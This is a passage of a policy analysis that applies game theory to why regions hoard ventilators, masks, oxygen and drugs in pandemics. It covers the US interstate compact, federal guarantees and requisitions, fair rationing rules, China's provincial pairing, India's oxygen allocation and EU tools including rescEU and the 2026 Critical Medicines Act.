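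Caparrós and Finus treat the ventilators, masks and patients that crossed borders in 2020 as transfers in kind, which take the place of money in their treaties. They point out that neither treaty theory nor the experiments have included such transfers. Masks suit this role because they help control the virus, but ventilators do not, so a theory of containment treaties that included transfers in kind would still not address much of the ventilator problem.

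### The American states' compact

American states have a lending agreement that they use almost every year. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) grew from an arrangement among a few states after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and Congress approved it four years later. All 50 states now belong, along with the District of Columbia and several territories. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), the professional body of state emergency managers, runs it. Its terms, from U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-321* (1996), cover most of the practical worries of a lender:

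| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Cost | The borrower repays operating costs, loss and damage, unless the lender waives them. |
| Liability | The lender's staff count as the borrower's agents and are not liable for acts in good faith, which excludes gross negligence and recklessness. |
| Injury | The lender pays compensation to its own injured staff and cannot reclaim it. |
| Licences | The borrower accepts licences from other member states. |
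| Refusal | A state may withhold whatever it needs for its own "reasonable protection". |
| Leaving | A state repeals its own law and gives 30 days' notice. Earlier obligations still stand. |

The right to refuse greatly weakens the duty to help. The law does not define "reasonable protection", so a state applies its own estimates of *p* and *L*, and a very cautious state can withhold everything. The compact removes financial and legal obstacles to lending but barely changes the lending condition itself. Repayment, like Cuomo's offer to pay for lost machines, does not reduce *L*.

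The law also has no clause allowing a lender to call equipment back early. According to NEMA's *EMAC Operations Manual* (2023), the two states sign a legally binding agreement for each loan, with start and end dates, and both must sign any amendment that extends it. A fixed end date lowers *r*, the chance of a late return. But a lender whose own wave arrives early has to rely on the borrower's goodwill or on terms it negotiated beforehand. Marianas Variety's *California counties scrambling to find ventilators* reported Newsom's broader promise to Californians that the machines would come back "if and when California needs them".

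The manual discusses reciprocity mostly in terms of money, warning that slow repayment makes the people and agencies that lend less likely to help next time. This is a small-scale version of the threat in the repeated game, except that it applies to unpaid bills rather than refusals to help. A state that declines to help loses no rights under the compact.

For local disasters this is enough. By EMAC's count, states sent 67,000 people to the Gulf Coast and elsewhere over 215 days after the 2005 hurricanes. Between 2016 and 2019, more than half the states asked for help, and every state but one gave some, according to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020). As with the fires in Sweden, *p* is close to zero and lenders risk little. A hurricane in Louisiana gives Ohio no reason to expect one the following week. Hurricanes also return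 every year, which keeps δ high.

In 2020 the president declared an emergency in all 50 states for the first time. By 9 April, California was lending ventilators through the compact to at least six states and the District of Columbia. Only two other states had shared anything for COVID-19 through the compact, and they sent protective equipment and a public health management team. NEMA's *California Shares Lifesaving Ventilators with Hard Hit States Through EMAC* (2020) describes the states as "understandably hesitant" to part with staff and supplies their own citizens might need. Trina Sheets, NEMA's director, hoped that states past their peaks would help those still approaching theirs.

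California's loan, which Newsom had announced as one to the federal reserve, shows that the system for moving ventilators worked once a state wanted to lend. *California Air National Guard flies ventilators to 4 states* (Cossel, 2020) describes two military aircraft leaving on 8 April, two days after the announcement, with 200 ventilators each. Nevada returned its 50 on 1 May, well before California's summer wave. This is weak evidence that borrowers return machines when giving them up is hard, because Nevada probably never needed the loan. It was using 44% of its roughly 700 ventilators on 6 April, which left about 400 idle when the loan was arranged, and 32% in early May (Las Vegas Sun, *Nevada returns 50 on-loan ventilators to California*).

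Staff were harder to share. A health worker who returned from another state had to quarantine for 14 days, so lending a nurse for two weeks left the lender short a nurse for four. NEMA drafted an order that governors could issue to let doctors and nurses in other states treat patients remotely, and several governors issued one. Remote care could spare local staff some work, but patients on ventilators still needed staff at the bedside.

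Seven north-eastern states, including New York and New Jersey, signed a separate agreement in early May to combine their orders for scarce equipment. Shortages were already easing, and the states soon turned to coordinating when beaches and restaurants would reopen. They decided that sharing details of trusted suppliers was more important than setting up joint purchasing immediately. The information would let them buy faster next time, but it would not stop them from bidding against one another.

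By December the virus was surging in many states at once. NEMA's *EMAC Committee Meeting Notes* (2020) record that states had no medical resources to share and that deployments for COVID-19 had been rare. Since March, the same states had sent more than 3,000 people to one another for wildfires, floods, hurricanes and civil unrest.

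## What a national government can add

Agreements among states cannot create equipment when all of them are short at once. A national government can buy and store its own equipment and give orders. It can also guarantee a loan of equipment between two regions, which gives the lender more reason to agree without forcing it to.

### A promise to replace late machines

In April 2020 Isla Globus-Harris and Elizabeth Hastings Roer, an economist at the RAND Corporation, proposed that the US federal government run a marketplace for loans of medical supplies between states. According to Colgate University, states that did not yet need their supplies would lend them to hot spots that promised to return them, and the government would replace whatever a borrower failed to send back.

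The promise lowers *r*, the chance that the machines are not back in time. In the game between North and South, *r* is 0.5 and the lender loses 3 lives on average. If the government replaces half of the late machines in time, *r* falls to 0.25 and the average loss to 1.5 lives. A region deciding on a single loan then lends if its α is above 0.05 instead of 0.1, so a region that counts a neighbour's life at a fifteenth of its own now lends. Between regions that expect to deal with each other again, the δ needed to sustain lending falls from about 0.18 to about 0.10. The promise helps most when lending is dangerous. If a wave at home is 90% likely and the machines would never return in time, as hospitals around Buffalo feared, halving *r* lowers the required δ from 0.95 to 0.62.

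A purely selfish region that expects nothing from its neighbour still refuses, because it would lose 1.5 lives by lending and save none of its own. RAND's *How to Reduce Medical Supply Shortfalls During Pandemics* (2020), a newsletter item on the proposal, describes a stronger incentive. Regions that release supplies and put off buying new ones would get priority access to supplies later. Suppose priority gives the lender extra machines in its own wave, beyond the 100 it lent. Without replacements, it would lose 15 lives on average in such a wave because of late returns. Fifty extra machines would save 15, so with more than 50 even a purely selfish region gains by lending. The chance of a wave does not affect this result, because both the loss and the reward occur only if there is one.

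The government must be able to honor a guarantee to replace lent ventilators that are not returned in time. On 1 April 2020 it had 9,404 ventilators in the national stockpile and 1,065 at the Defense Department, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. If states had lent 20,000 machines under such a guarantee and half came back late, the government would have needed 2,000 replacements if one lender in five had a wave in the meantime. If all of them did, it would have needed 10,000, nearly everything it had. Globus-Harris accordingly said that the plan had to be combined with more manufacturing. On 14 April President Trump predicted that manufacturers would build over 32,000 ventilators before June and at least 150,000 during 2020, according to The Hill's *Trump announces new initiative for hospitals to lend unused ventilators*. A promise to replace a machine was therefore much more credible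 for June than for April.

Even a well-stocked guarantor may be tempted to break its promise to a state that lent machines. When the lending state's own wave comes, another state may be able to save more lives with the same machines, and a government that counts all lives equally would rather send them there. It will keep its promise only if it cares enough about being believed next time. In early April 2020 the Trump administration was not claiming the role of guarantor. *'Either Be In Or Out, Folks'* (2020), a KFF Health News digest of press coverage, includes a report that Trump was insisting states should have built their own reserves, which gave governors good reason to keep spare machines at home.

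### Taking supplies by order

A government that requisitions equipment replaces the owner's judgement with its own, so the owner's α no longer matters. In principle it can then act like the central planner, but the owner still decides what to buy and what to report.

In the spring of 2020, federal agencies mostly intercepted goods on order and left machines already in hospitals alone. They used the Defense Production Act to put their own contracts ahead of other buyers', according to the National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022). The KFF Health News digest lists some of the results. Massachusetts had confirmed a very large order of protective equipment when the administration took control of the shipments. A Kentucky hospital system lost four deliveries because its broker pulled out after FEMA commandeered the goods. Colorado Governor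 Jared Polis thought the state had secured 500 ventilators before they were "swept up by FEMA".

The threat of seizure discourages buying. In the stockpiling example, a ventilator cost $20,000 and the last one a region bought was worth $25,000 to it. If the region thinks the government is more than 20% likely to take that ventilator in a pandemic, the ventilator is worth less than $20,000 to the region, so the region doesn't buy it.

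Federal seizure also encourages hiding. Governor Larry Hogan of Maryland bought 500,000 coronavirus tests from South Korea in April 2020 and said publicly that the National Guard was protecting them at an undisclosed location because federal agents had taken other states' supplies. Hogan could disclose the purchase because the tests were under guard. A hospital with 30 spare ventilators and no guards would have had reason not to report them.

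Penalties can deter owners from hiding machines, but must be large when detection is unlikely. In the running example, a selfish owner loses 0.03 lives on average for each machine that leaves. If inspectors find one hidden machine in ten, the penalty for each one found must hurt the owner as much as losing 0.3 lives, the most that the machine could save at home in a wave. If the government also guarantees replacement and halves *r*, half that penalty is enough.

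### Getting owners to reveal what they have

Hospital wards face the same choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether to reveal or conceal their free beds. Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, uses a game to explain why AI tools that save staff time have done little for hospital systems as a whole. Revealing a bed brings the ward a new patient, with extra work and risk, while the benefit of smoother admissions goes mostly to others. A ward gains almost nothing by revealing its beds when the other wards conceal theirs, so all of them concealing is a Nash equilibrium.

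Ercole compares three ways of changing this, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a ward loses 5 by revealing a bed and 1 by concealing it, and gains 0.5 from smoother admissions if it reveals its bed alone.

| What changes | Payoff from revealing | Payoff from concealing | The ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.5 | −1 | conceals |
| Software saves 0.5 of effort either way | −4 | −0.5 | conceals |
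| Managers notice one concealed bed in four and impose a penalty of 10 | −4.5 | −3.5 | conceals |
| The same, with a penalty of 20 | −4.5 | −6 | reveals |
| Extra staff arrive with each patient, so revealing costs 1 | −0.5 | −1 | reveals |

Making the work easier doesn't change the advantage of concealing a bed over revealing it. Making beds visible works only if the expected penalty exceeds that advantage, and Ercole notes that wards may learn to avoid detection. Limiting the ward's loss changes its choice without any monitoring. Ercole infers that it is then an equilibrium for all wards to reveal their beds, but this holds only if no ward does better by hiding its bed once the others have revealed theirs. A ward might do better, because admissions may by then run smoothly enough without its bed. In the last row this doesn't happen, because revealing leaves a ward no worse off than concealing.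 The paper has no data, so it shows only which remedies could work in principle.

A national government can limit a region's risk from lending equipment by guaranteeing help if it runs short, and can make spare equipment visible by keeping an inventory. The United States tried an inventory in April 2020. The American Hospital Association's *Public-private Effort Launched to Help Distribute Existing Ventilators to High-need Areas* (2020) announced the Dynamic Ventilator Reserve, an online list of ventilators that hospitals were willing to lend. Trump said that hospitals had 60,000 unused ventilators and that the government would help lenders that ran short. The list eventually held nearly 3,000, about 5% of the 60,000 Trump cited. According to the American Hospital Association's *August 2021 Update* (2021), the first request came only on 14 July, and the reserve arranged loans of just over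 100 ventilators.

This is a poor test of whether hospitals will share, because by the time the list was running, New York's peak had passed and new machines were arriving. White House economists had also calculated that the 95,000 ventilators in American hospitals and 10,000 in the stockpile would cover even the worst official scenario if hospitals exchanged their surplus, according to an article reprinted by Clarksville Online (2020). With so little demand, 3,000 machines were plenty. The low number still fits Ercole's argument, because hospitals chose which machines to list, faced no penalty for leaving others off, and had only an informal assurance of federal help.

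### Sharing out a central stock

A government with its own stock has to decide how much to send to the first regions that ask. On 1 April FEMA announced that it would ship ventilators only for needs arising within 72 hours, according to its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020). This kept machines from sitting idle in states that had asked early, but it set nothing aside for states whose peak was weeks away. FEMA treated protective equipment the same way, and a stock that would normally have lasted a year ran out in weeks, according to Chicago Booth.

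Serving regions in the order they ask wastes nothing and is easy to explain, but regions hit later find the stockpile empty. They can foresee this, so they hold on to whatever they have. Allen (2021), in *How to distribute scarce medical supplies in a pandemic*, explains that if every region is promised the same fixed share of its request, the supply runs out when need is higher than expected and some goes unused when need is lower.

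Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, propose a rule called projected proportional allocation. When a region asks for *d* units and the government has *s* left, it sends

*s* × *d* / (*d* + *μ*)

or *d*, if that is smaller. Here *μ* is the current forecast of everything that later regions will need. The government updates *μ* before each decision. In effect it pretends that the latest forecast is correct and gives every region the same share of its need.

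Suppose the government has 150,000 masks and expects three regions to need 100,000 each, one after another. The first needs 100,000, as expected. In a mild epidemic, the other two need 50,000 each. In a severe one, the second needs 100,000 and the third 150,000. In either case, the government can predict the third region's need from the second's request. The table shows the share of its need that each region receives, in order.

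| Rule | Mild epidemic | Severe epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| Fixed share of 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% (50,000 masks left over) | 50%, 50%, 33% |
| Projected proportional | 50%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 40%, 40% |
| Perfect foresight | 75%, 75%, 75% | 43%, 43%, 43% |

Manshadi and colleagues judge a rule by its expected minimum fill rate, which is the share of its need that the worst-served region receives, averaged over possible epidemics. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in putting the worst-off first. No rule can do very well by this measure. Suppose the government has 100 masks, the first region needs 100, and a second has an even chance of needing 100 or none. If the government sends the first region all its masks, the worst-served region gets either all it needs or nothing, which averages 50%. If it sends half, the worst-served region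 gets 50% either way. A government that knew the second region's need in advance would average 75%.

They prove that no rule can guarantee more than theirs for a given number of regions and a given ratio of expected need to supply. With four regions and supply equal to expected need, their rule guarantees 60%, compared with 41% for the best fixed share.

The projected rule did better than its guarantee in 1,000 simulated epidemics that spread along a line of four places, with peaks about three weeks apart. The worst-served place received 78% of its need on average, compared with 83% under perfect foresight and 54% under the best fixed share, which was 100%, or first come, first served. When the planners overestimated need by about a quarter, the worst-served place still received 78% under the projected rule, but it received 47% under the fixed share, which left more than a fifth of the supply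 unused.

An earlier version of the study used IHME's projections of 1 April 2020 for the American states. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers grouped states by the week when intensive care demand was projected to peak: five states in the first week of April, seven and Washington, DC in the second, 17 in the third and 20 later. In 10,000 simulations, their rule beat other rationing policies by up to 33%. That margin depends on how well the simulated errors match real ones, and IHME's forecasts for New York were wrong by far more than a quarter.

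A region that expects a share of the central stock later has less to lose by lending now. If it can count on the government to fill 60% of any shortage during its own wave, *L* falls from 30 to 12 in the running example, and the expected loss from lending falls from 3 lives to 1.2. If the stock is allocated first come, first served, a region late in the queue doesn't get this reduction.

Because shares depend on stated need, a region can get more by overstating its need, just as it can with a private supplier. Manshadi and colleagues set this problem aside, arguing that officials can verify need in a disaster and that American law punishes false claims severely. But an honest estimate can also be far too high, as New York's projection of its need for hospital beds was. Under the rule, each region also gets a single, final shipment, which suits masks better than ventilators, since a government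 can move ventilators from one region to the next.

### Assigning a helper to each hit region

When 40 states could help New York, each can wait for the others, and a national government can end the waiting by naming the helper. Pilch (2020) suggested this for the United States on 9 April 2020 in *Regional Pairing to Mitigate Overwhelmed Healthcare Systems*. Pilch, who directs a programme on chemical and biological weapons at the Middlebury Institute, classed a state as in immediate need if it had at least one case per 3,000 people. A state had a surplus if it had fewer than one case per 6,000 people and at least one staffed hospital bed per 500. These criteria gave 11 areas in need and 15 with a surplus, which Pilch grouped into nine pairs, partly by distance.

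| In need | Paired with |
|---|---|
| New York | Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota |
| New Jersey | Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas |
| Louisiana | Arkansas |
| Massachusetts, Connecticut, Vermont | North Carolina, South Carolina |
| Washington State | Montana |
| District of Columbia | Virginia, West Virginia |
| Michigan | Ohio |
| Colorado | Wyoming |
| Illinois | Kentucky |

States that helped would receive more than the value of what they sent, so even a selfish state would have a reason to take part. The federal government would replace used supplies, return equipment if the helper's own wave came, and protect helpers with border controls and contact tracing, which lower *p*. Taking part would remain voluntary.

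The pairs are badly matched in size. New York, with more than 19 million people, is paired with three states that have under 4 million between them, while New Jersey, with 9 million, is paired with three states, including Texas, that have about 36 million. Pilch called the matching preliminary, and a government could weight it by spare ventilators and nurses. The timing would have suited New York's partners, since the Dakotas' worst wave came in the autumn, months after New York could have returned anything it borrowed.

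Pilch's model was China, where the central government made provinces responsible for sending staff, ventilators and masks to particular cities in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. By the Chinese government's count, 19 provinces supported 16 cities and prefectures outside Wuhan, the provincial capital. Between 24 January and 8 March 2020, 42,600 medical workers went to Hubei, roughly one in 200 of the country's doctors and nurses, so each province gave up only a small part of its staff.

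Pilch credits the influx with helping to stem the outbreak while the provinces that sent help stayed comparatively stable. No comparison shows how much of this was due to the pairing. The government had also sealed off Wuhan and much of Hubei, which protected those provinces from infection. Refusing to help would also have hurt provincial leaders, because the ruling party decides their careers, a power that an American president does not have over governors.

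### Oxygen in India

Pairing could not have solved India's oxygen shortage in April and May 2021, because large parts of the country were hit at once. Medical oxygen is used up when given to patients, and most states expected to need all they had, so *p* and *r* were both close to 1. A state would have given some up only if it valued its neighbours' lives almost as highly as its own. The central government took over allocating oxygen among the states. Delhi, which made almost none, complained that officials in neighbouring states were stopping tankers on their way to its hospitals, and on 22 April the central government ordered all states to let oxygen through.

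States then fought over their allocations in court. In early May the Supreme Court told the central government to supply Delhi with 700 tonnes of oxygen a day, up from a recent allocation of 490. Karnataka's High Court ordered an increase in the state's allocation from 965 tonnes to 1,200, and the Supreme Court let the order stand. Because the national supply was limited, each order left less for states that had not sued, so suing early became another way to get oxygen ahead of others.

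The Supreme Court tried to replace these separate disputes with a common method. In an order released on 8 May, it appointed a national task force of 12 members, mostly doctors, to work out a scientific basis for allocating oxygen. The central government's existing formula assumed 24 litres a minute for every intensive-care bed and 10 litres a minute for half of the other beds. A hospital with 100 intensive-care beds and 200 others would get 3,400 litres a minute, or nearly 7 tonnes a day. The court objected that the formula left out ambulances and patients treated at home.

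Measuring need was as hard as choosing a formula. In June a group that had audited Delhi's hospitals reported that the city had claimed to use more than 1,100 tonnes of oxygen a day, when the formula implied about 290 for its beds. Part of the gap came from four hospitals with few beds and implausibly large claims. Delhi's government rejected the finding, and the head of the audit group cautioned that the report was interim. A proportional rule would have sent Delhi nearly four times as much oxygen under the city's figure as under the formula's, so even a fair rule would not have settled the main dispute.

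### A badly informed or partisan centre

All of these instruments assume that the government knows where equipment is and uses it impartially. In April 2020 the American government knew its own stock but had published no count of what each state held and would need. Anand Parekh, a former health official, told The Washington Times that without such a count it was hard to decide where scarce ventilators should go. FEMA began asking states how many usable ventilators and intensive-care beds they had only as part of the request process, according to the American Hospital Association's *FEMA implements ventilator request process* (2020). It therefore learned less about states with machines to spare than about states requesting help.

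Some instruments require less information than others. A guarantor needs to know only what it has promised and what it has in store, because owners decide what they can spare. A government that requisitions machines has to judge every owner's *p* and *L*. A uniform order avoids those judgments but is wrong in many places. Cuomo's 20% applied equally to a hospital expecting its peak in a week and to one expecting none.

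*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control* (Jia, Mate and colleagues, 2022) models this tension for social distancing. A national government recommends a level of strictness, states respond, and counties then choose what to do. Each state or county weighs infections against the cost of restrictions and incurs a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the recommendation above it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.01 and a deviation of 0.5 incurs 0.25, so small deviations are barely penalized. Leaving decisions to lower levels usually raised the total cost, but it did better than one uniform central policy within a small range of conditions. A uniform rule is more costly for equipment where local needs differ, because a machine taken from one county goes to another.

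Favouritism is harder to guard against. On 8 April 2020, days after Polis's complaint, Trump announced that the government would send Colorado 100 ventilators at the request of Senator Cory Gardner, a Republican who was up for re-election that year. Colorado needed the ventilators, and one case cannot show that party affiliation determined how supplies were allocated. But it gave governors reason to think that help depended on whom they knew. A published formula leaves less room for favouritism, because any state can check its share against its neighbours'. The projected proportional rule has that advantage, although whoever supplies the forecast can still bias the allocation.

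Distrust weakens a guarantee most, because a guarantee's effect depends on how much the lender trusts the guarantor. If a governor from the other party thinks the government would replace only one late machine in ten, *r* falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, and the δ needed for lending falls only from about 0.18 to about 0.17.

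## The European Union and the World Health Organization as coordinators

A national government can requisition ventilators, but the European Commission cannot, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has even less power. The EU and the WHO rely on rules and money that their members agreed to beforehand. The EU has five main tools against hoarding, each of which deals with a different cause. The Council in the table is the body where ministers of the 27 national governments vote.

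| EU tool | Failure it addresses | Who decides | Who pays | Can a member refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reserve (rescEU) | Nobody lends scarce equipment | The Commission | The EU budget | It need not host stock, but a host has no veto over its use in the EU |
| Joint purchasing | Members outbid one another | The governments taking part | Each government, for what it orders | Yes, before signing |
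| Limits on export bans | Members block sales to neighbours | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | No fund exists | No, but it can plead public health |
| Shared data on stocks | Members hide their stocks or do not know them | Members report, EU bodies compile | Both | Partly, on security grounds |
| Emergency powers of 2022 | Decisions come too late | The Council | The EU budget and members | The others can outvote it, but it need not join a purchase |

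### A reserve that belongs to no member

Under rescEU, a member state stores equipment at the EU's expense. EU civil protection law lets the Commission decide which country gets it, in coordination with the host and the country asking for help. The host may use the stock at home when the EU scheme does not need it. Because no region has to decide whether to lend, the host's α and its fears about a coming wave matter much less.

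Help from members' own stocks is less certain, because each country still decides whether to offer anything. Countries can commit teams and equipment to a pool in advance, but they may hold them back in a domestic emergency. The pool is weakest in a pandemic, when hospitals need it most, because almost every country then has a domestic emergency.

The reserve is vulnerable because host countries store the masks, while the Commission has only a legal claim to them. A government in the middle of its own wave might ignore that claim. Spreading the stock across countries limits the damage. If nine countries each hold a ninth, one that refuses to release its share withholds 11% of the stock.

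Money is the tighter limit. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament asked for €12.42 billion for civil protection and health emergencies in 2028–2034, compared with the Commission's €10.68 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). Parliament wanted 40% of it for health emergencies, which would be about €5 billion, or roughly €1.60 a year for each EU resident. Europe needed an estimated 10 million masks a day in April 2020. A 90-day supply at that rate would cost €450 million at 50 cents a mask. That is nearly two-thirds of one year's health money, and the EU would also have to pay for storage, drugs and ventilators.

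The Council agreed a partial negotiating position on the same two subjects on 20 November, according to the Council of the European Union's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). The final sum depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which every national government must approve. One member can therefore delay the money for the reserve, although it could not veto the use of masks the EU had already paid for.

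A larger reserve also gives members a reason to buy less, because each of 27 health ministries could count the same 900 million masks as its own safety margin, just as the hospitals did with their shared cache. The EU's 2025 stockpiling strategy tries to prevent this with a network where members compare stocks to find gaps and duplications, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU Stockpiling and Medical Countermeasures Strategies to strengthen crisis readiness*. But duplicate mask stocks in two countries only waste money if their epidemics peak months apart. Both stocks are useful if the epidemics peak together.

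### Buying together

In September 2026 the European Commission published *From preparedness to action*, a handbook on buying medical supplies in a crisis. One reason it gives for buying together is that members want to manage competition between themselves for limited supplies. A larger buyer can also bargain harder, and one that backs several unproven vaccines at once is less likely to end up without one that works.

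The handbook covers three purchasing methods. The Commission can act as a wholesaler, buying goods itself and passing them on to members, in which case it carries the risk that nobody wants them. In a joint procurement, several governments share one tender, and each then places and pays for its own orders. The Commission can also buy on behalf of members that give it a mandate, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines.

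A joint purchase can end a bidding war only if its members stay in it. In the invented auction for a million masks, North and South each gain $2.5 million if a single buyer pays $1 a mask for both. But if South joins and then privately offers the seller $3 a mask, it gets all the masks and gains $3 million, while North gets nothing. A fine of just over $500,000 would deter South if such deals were always discovered. If only one in four were, the fine would have to exceed $2 million.

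The EU's 2022 law on cross-border health threats allows a joint purchase to restrict parallel deals by the countries taking part. NRI Digital, a trade publisher, expected the clause to force governments to choose between the national and the EU route. It also reported that some had used both because joint contracts for intensive-care drugs were delayed in 2020. The restriction can leave countries short of supplies when the joint purchase fails. A government that had promised in February 2020 to buy masks only through the EU's first tender, which attracted no offers, would have gone through the whole first wave without them.

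Most joint purchasing has required much less of its members. The EU's Joint Procurement Agreement is voluntary, and 39 countries had signed it by July 2026, according to ESWI's *In the media*, a page run by a group of influenza scientists. A recent contract under the agreement, requested by six countries, gives access to up to 24 million doses of a Moderna vaccine against a respiratory virus, with no minimum purchase. Members lose nothing by signing, but a manufacturer cannot justify building a production line for orders that may never come, so the contract does little to increase supply.

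Joint purchasing also leaves open how to divide the goods. The EU offered members COVID-19 vaccine doses in proportion to population, and countries that wanted more could buy what others declined. By March 2021, several members that had declined doses had fallen behind and complained. When Pfizer brought forward 10 million doses, most governments gave up part of their share to help five of the worst-supplied countries, but Austria, Czechia and Slovenia kept their full population shares. Each member shared only as much as it agreed to. Population share is also a poor guide to need when one country is in the middle of a wave and another is not.

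A buyer for 27 countries can also hoard on a larger scale. By the end of 2021 the Commission had signed contracts for up to 4.6 billion vaccine doses, about ten for each EU resident, according to a 2022 report by the European Court of Auditors. Many of these doses were ordered in case some vaccines failed, and some contracts were only options, but the orders still put the EU ahead of countries that had no vaccine.

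### Limits on export bans

The EU treaties forbid members to restrict exports to one another unless they can justify the restriction, for example on grounds of public health. The government imposing the restriction first decides for itself whether it is justified. The Commission can object and, if the government persists, take it to the Court of Justice, but a case can take years and an epidemic wave lasts weeks. The rules help mainly by strengthening the Commission's position in negotiations. In March 2020, for example, it bargained with France and Germany by offering an EU-wide export permit scheme.

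A lawful restriction has to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. This resembles the test that separates hoarding from a prudent reserve, but the law has no formula for weighing a patient in Lombardy against a possible future patient in Bavaria. In guidance issued that month, the Commission argued that a simple export ban does not get masks to the people who need them most. A government that expects its own wave can reply that Italian hospitals will not return the masks when it needs them.

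The EU can control exports to the rest of the world much faster, because the Commission runs those controls itself. In March 2021 Italy, with the Commission's approval, stopped 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca vaccine from going to Australia, which then had very few cases. A central planner might have done the same, since the doses would probably save more lives in Italy. But the scheme's purpose was to protect EU supply, so the EU would have had the same reason to stop doses going to a country in greater need, and removing barriers between members does not make them give more weight to outsiders.

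### Drug stocks and the Critical Medicines Act

A government can hoard drugs without owning them by ordering companies to keep stock inside its borders. Suppose a company makes 1.2 million packs of an antibiotic a month, and a country that uses a fifth of them requires six months' supply in local warehouses. The company must set aside 1.44 million packs. If it has six months and cannot raise output, it must divert 240,000 packs a month, and the other countries' supply falls by a quarter. If it has two years, their supply falls by about 6%.

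The European Parliament approved the Critical Medicines Act on 25 November 2026, along with a wider reform of drug law (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). Tomislav Sokol, the Croatian member who steered the Act through Parliament, told the Croatian press that some countries hold up to six months' stock, which leaves others short. He said the Act expressly forbids this (Šaravanja, *Kraj gomilanju zaliha na štetu drugih?*, 2026).

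The agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is weaker than Sokol's account. Governments endorsed it on 30 June, but it still needed the Council's formal approval after the vote. Article 20 provides that one member's stock requirements "shall not result in any negative impact in other Member States", but the same sentence ties this to respect for the principles of proportionality, transparency and solidarity. A government could therefore argue that a proportionate requirement complies even if a neighbour loses some supply. The Act sets no maximum for stock requirements, in months or in packs, and has no penalty of its own.

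Article 20 also covers only the stocks that governments require companies to hold. The preamble distinguishes these from publicly owned crisis stockpiles, so a ministry can build its own stockpile without breaking the rule. The Act covers medicines, so it would not have applied to France's 117 million masks in early 2020 or to any country's idle ventilators.

Governments must tell a new Critical Medicines Coordination Group when they intend to impose or significantly change a stock requirement, and again once they have done so. The European Medicines Agency will publish an overview of which drugs each country's rules cover and how much stock they require. The group, in which every member has one vote, can issue opinions by a two-thirds majority but cannot overturn a requirement. The *Critical Medicines Regulation Position Paper* (2025) from Medicines for Europe, the association of generic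 drug makers, went further, calling for governments to notify the Commission in advance and for automatic reviews of any requirement above a set size. The association's members pay for these stocks, so they gain from smaller ones, but an automatic review would also have protected small countries that nobody consults.

The Act does offer a way to release stock in a shortage. A country that runs critically short of a drug can ask the others for help under a Voluntary Solidarity Mechanism. If that fails, a steering group of national and EU medicines officials may recommend that governments "consider suspending or adapting contingency stock requirements", so that companies can send the drug where it is needed. This helps because companies usually want to sell the stock and the national rule stops them. The recommendation is not binding, so a government with an α near zero would keep its rule,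 though the other members would see it do so.

Other parts of the Act add supply or commit buyers. Five or more members can ask the Commission to buy a medicine for them at their own expense. They must first accept binding minimum quantities, and the Commission can make them promise not to enter competing purchases afterwards. This arrangement is much closer than the Moderna contract to the single buyer in the auction example. Members can also explore reserving factory capacity jointly, which would stop a factory from promising the same emergency output to several of them. A member that has subsidised a factory may ask it to supply other members that run short, and the company must then make its "best efforts" to do so. A member without a factory can ask the subsidising government to make that request.

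The Commission's first proposal, in March 2025, had no common framework for these stocks, although an advisory body had recommended one. Euronews (2025) quoted one objection: "It cannot happen again that larger states stockpile medicines without sharing them". In its opinion *Critical Medicines Act*, the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil groups, asked for a unified framework with coordinated distribution. Parliament and the Council settled for common principles and an exchange of information.

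### Reporting what is in the warehouse

In 2020, governments withheld information about their stocks or did not have it. The EU has since built a platform at the European Medicines Agency to monitor drug shortages. The EESC wanted it to show stock levels in real time and how much members could redistribute, but the Act requires less. When a country has asked for help under the solidarity mechanism, the others must supply up-to-date figures on request, "where reasonably possible", and only for stock that they themselves identify as available for reallocation. Members may also withhold information that concerns their essential security interests.

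A ministry that fears losing its reserve can therefore report that it has nothing to spare. As in Ercole's model of hospital wards, asking for figures does not by itself change that choice. The medicines rules impose no penalty for understating stocks, but they keep the risk of honest reporting low because declaring a surplus does not commit its owner to anything. The overview of national requirements may be more useful than the stock figures, since laws are public and no ministry can hide a six-month stock requirement.

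Poor data also weakened the EU's own forecasts. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the European Medicines Agency and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) had not been fully prepared for a pandemic as severe as COVID-19, but had managed well once it began. The ECDC at first underestimated the danger, and member states sent it figures that were hard to compare. A government that relied on the ECDC's assessment in January 2020 would have bought too little, and one that relied on its pessimistic forecast for intensive care in late March might have refused a neighbour's patients.

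### The emergency powers of 2022

Two EU laws from 2022 govern the response to health emergencies. The first lets the Commission recognise a public health emergency for the whole EU, which allows joint stockpiling and purchasing and the deployment of a health task force, according to a European Parliament summary. Once it does, the second lets the Council activate stronger measures if the Commission proposes them, overseen by a board of Commission and national representatives. These allow the EU to buy supplies for members that want it to, draw on emergency funds and monitor factories (Wired-Gov's *Council adopts law on the emergency framework regarding medical countermeasures*). The Commission also lists the supplies that matter in the crisis and tracks supply and demand for them.

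In early 2020, governments spent six weeks agreeing on a tender for protective equipment. An emergency framework already in law could have shortened that delay. The Council activates the measures in the EU's current framework by a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that votes against can still decline to buy through the Commission. The framework does not allow the EU to take one member's stock or send it to another.

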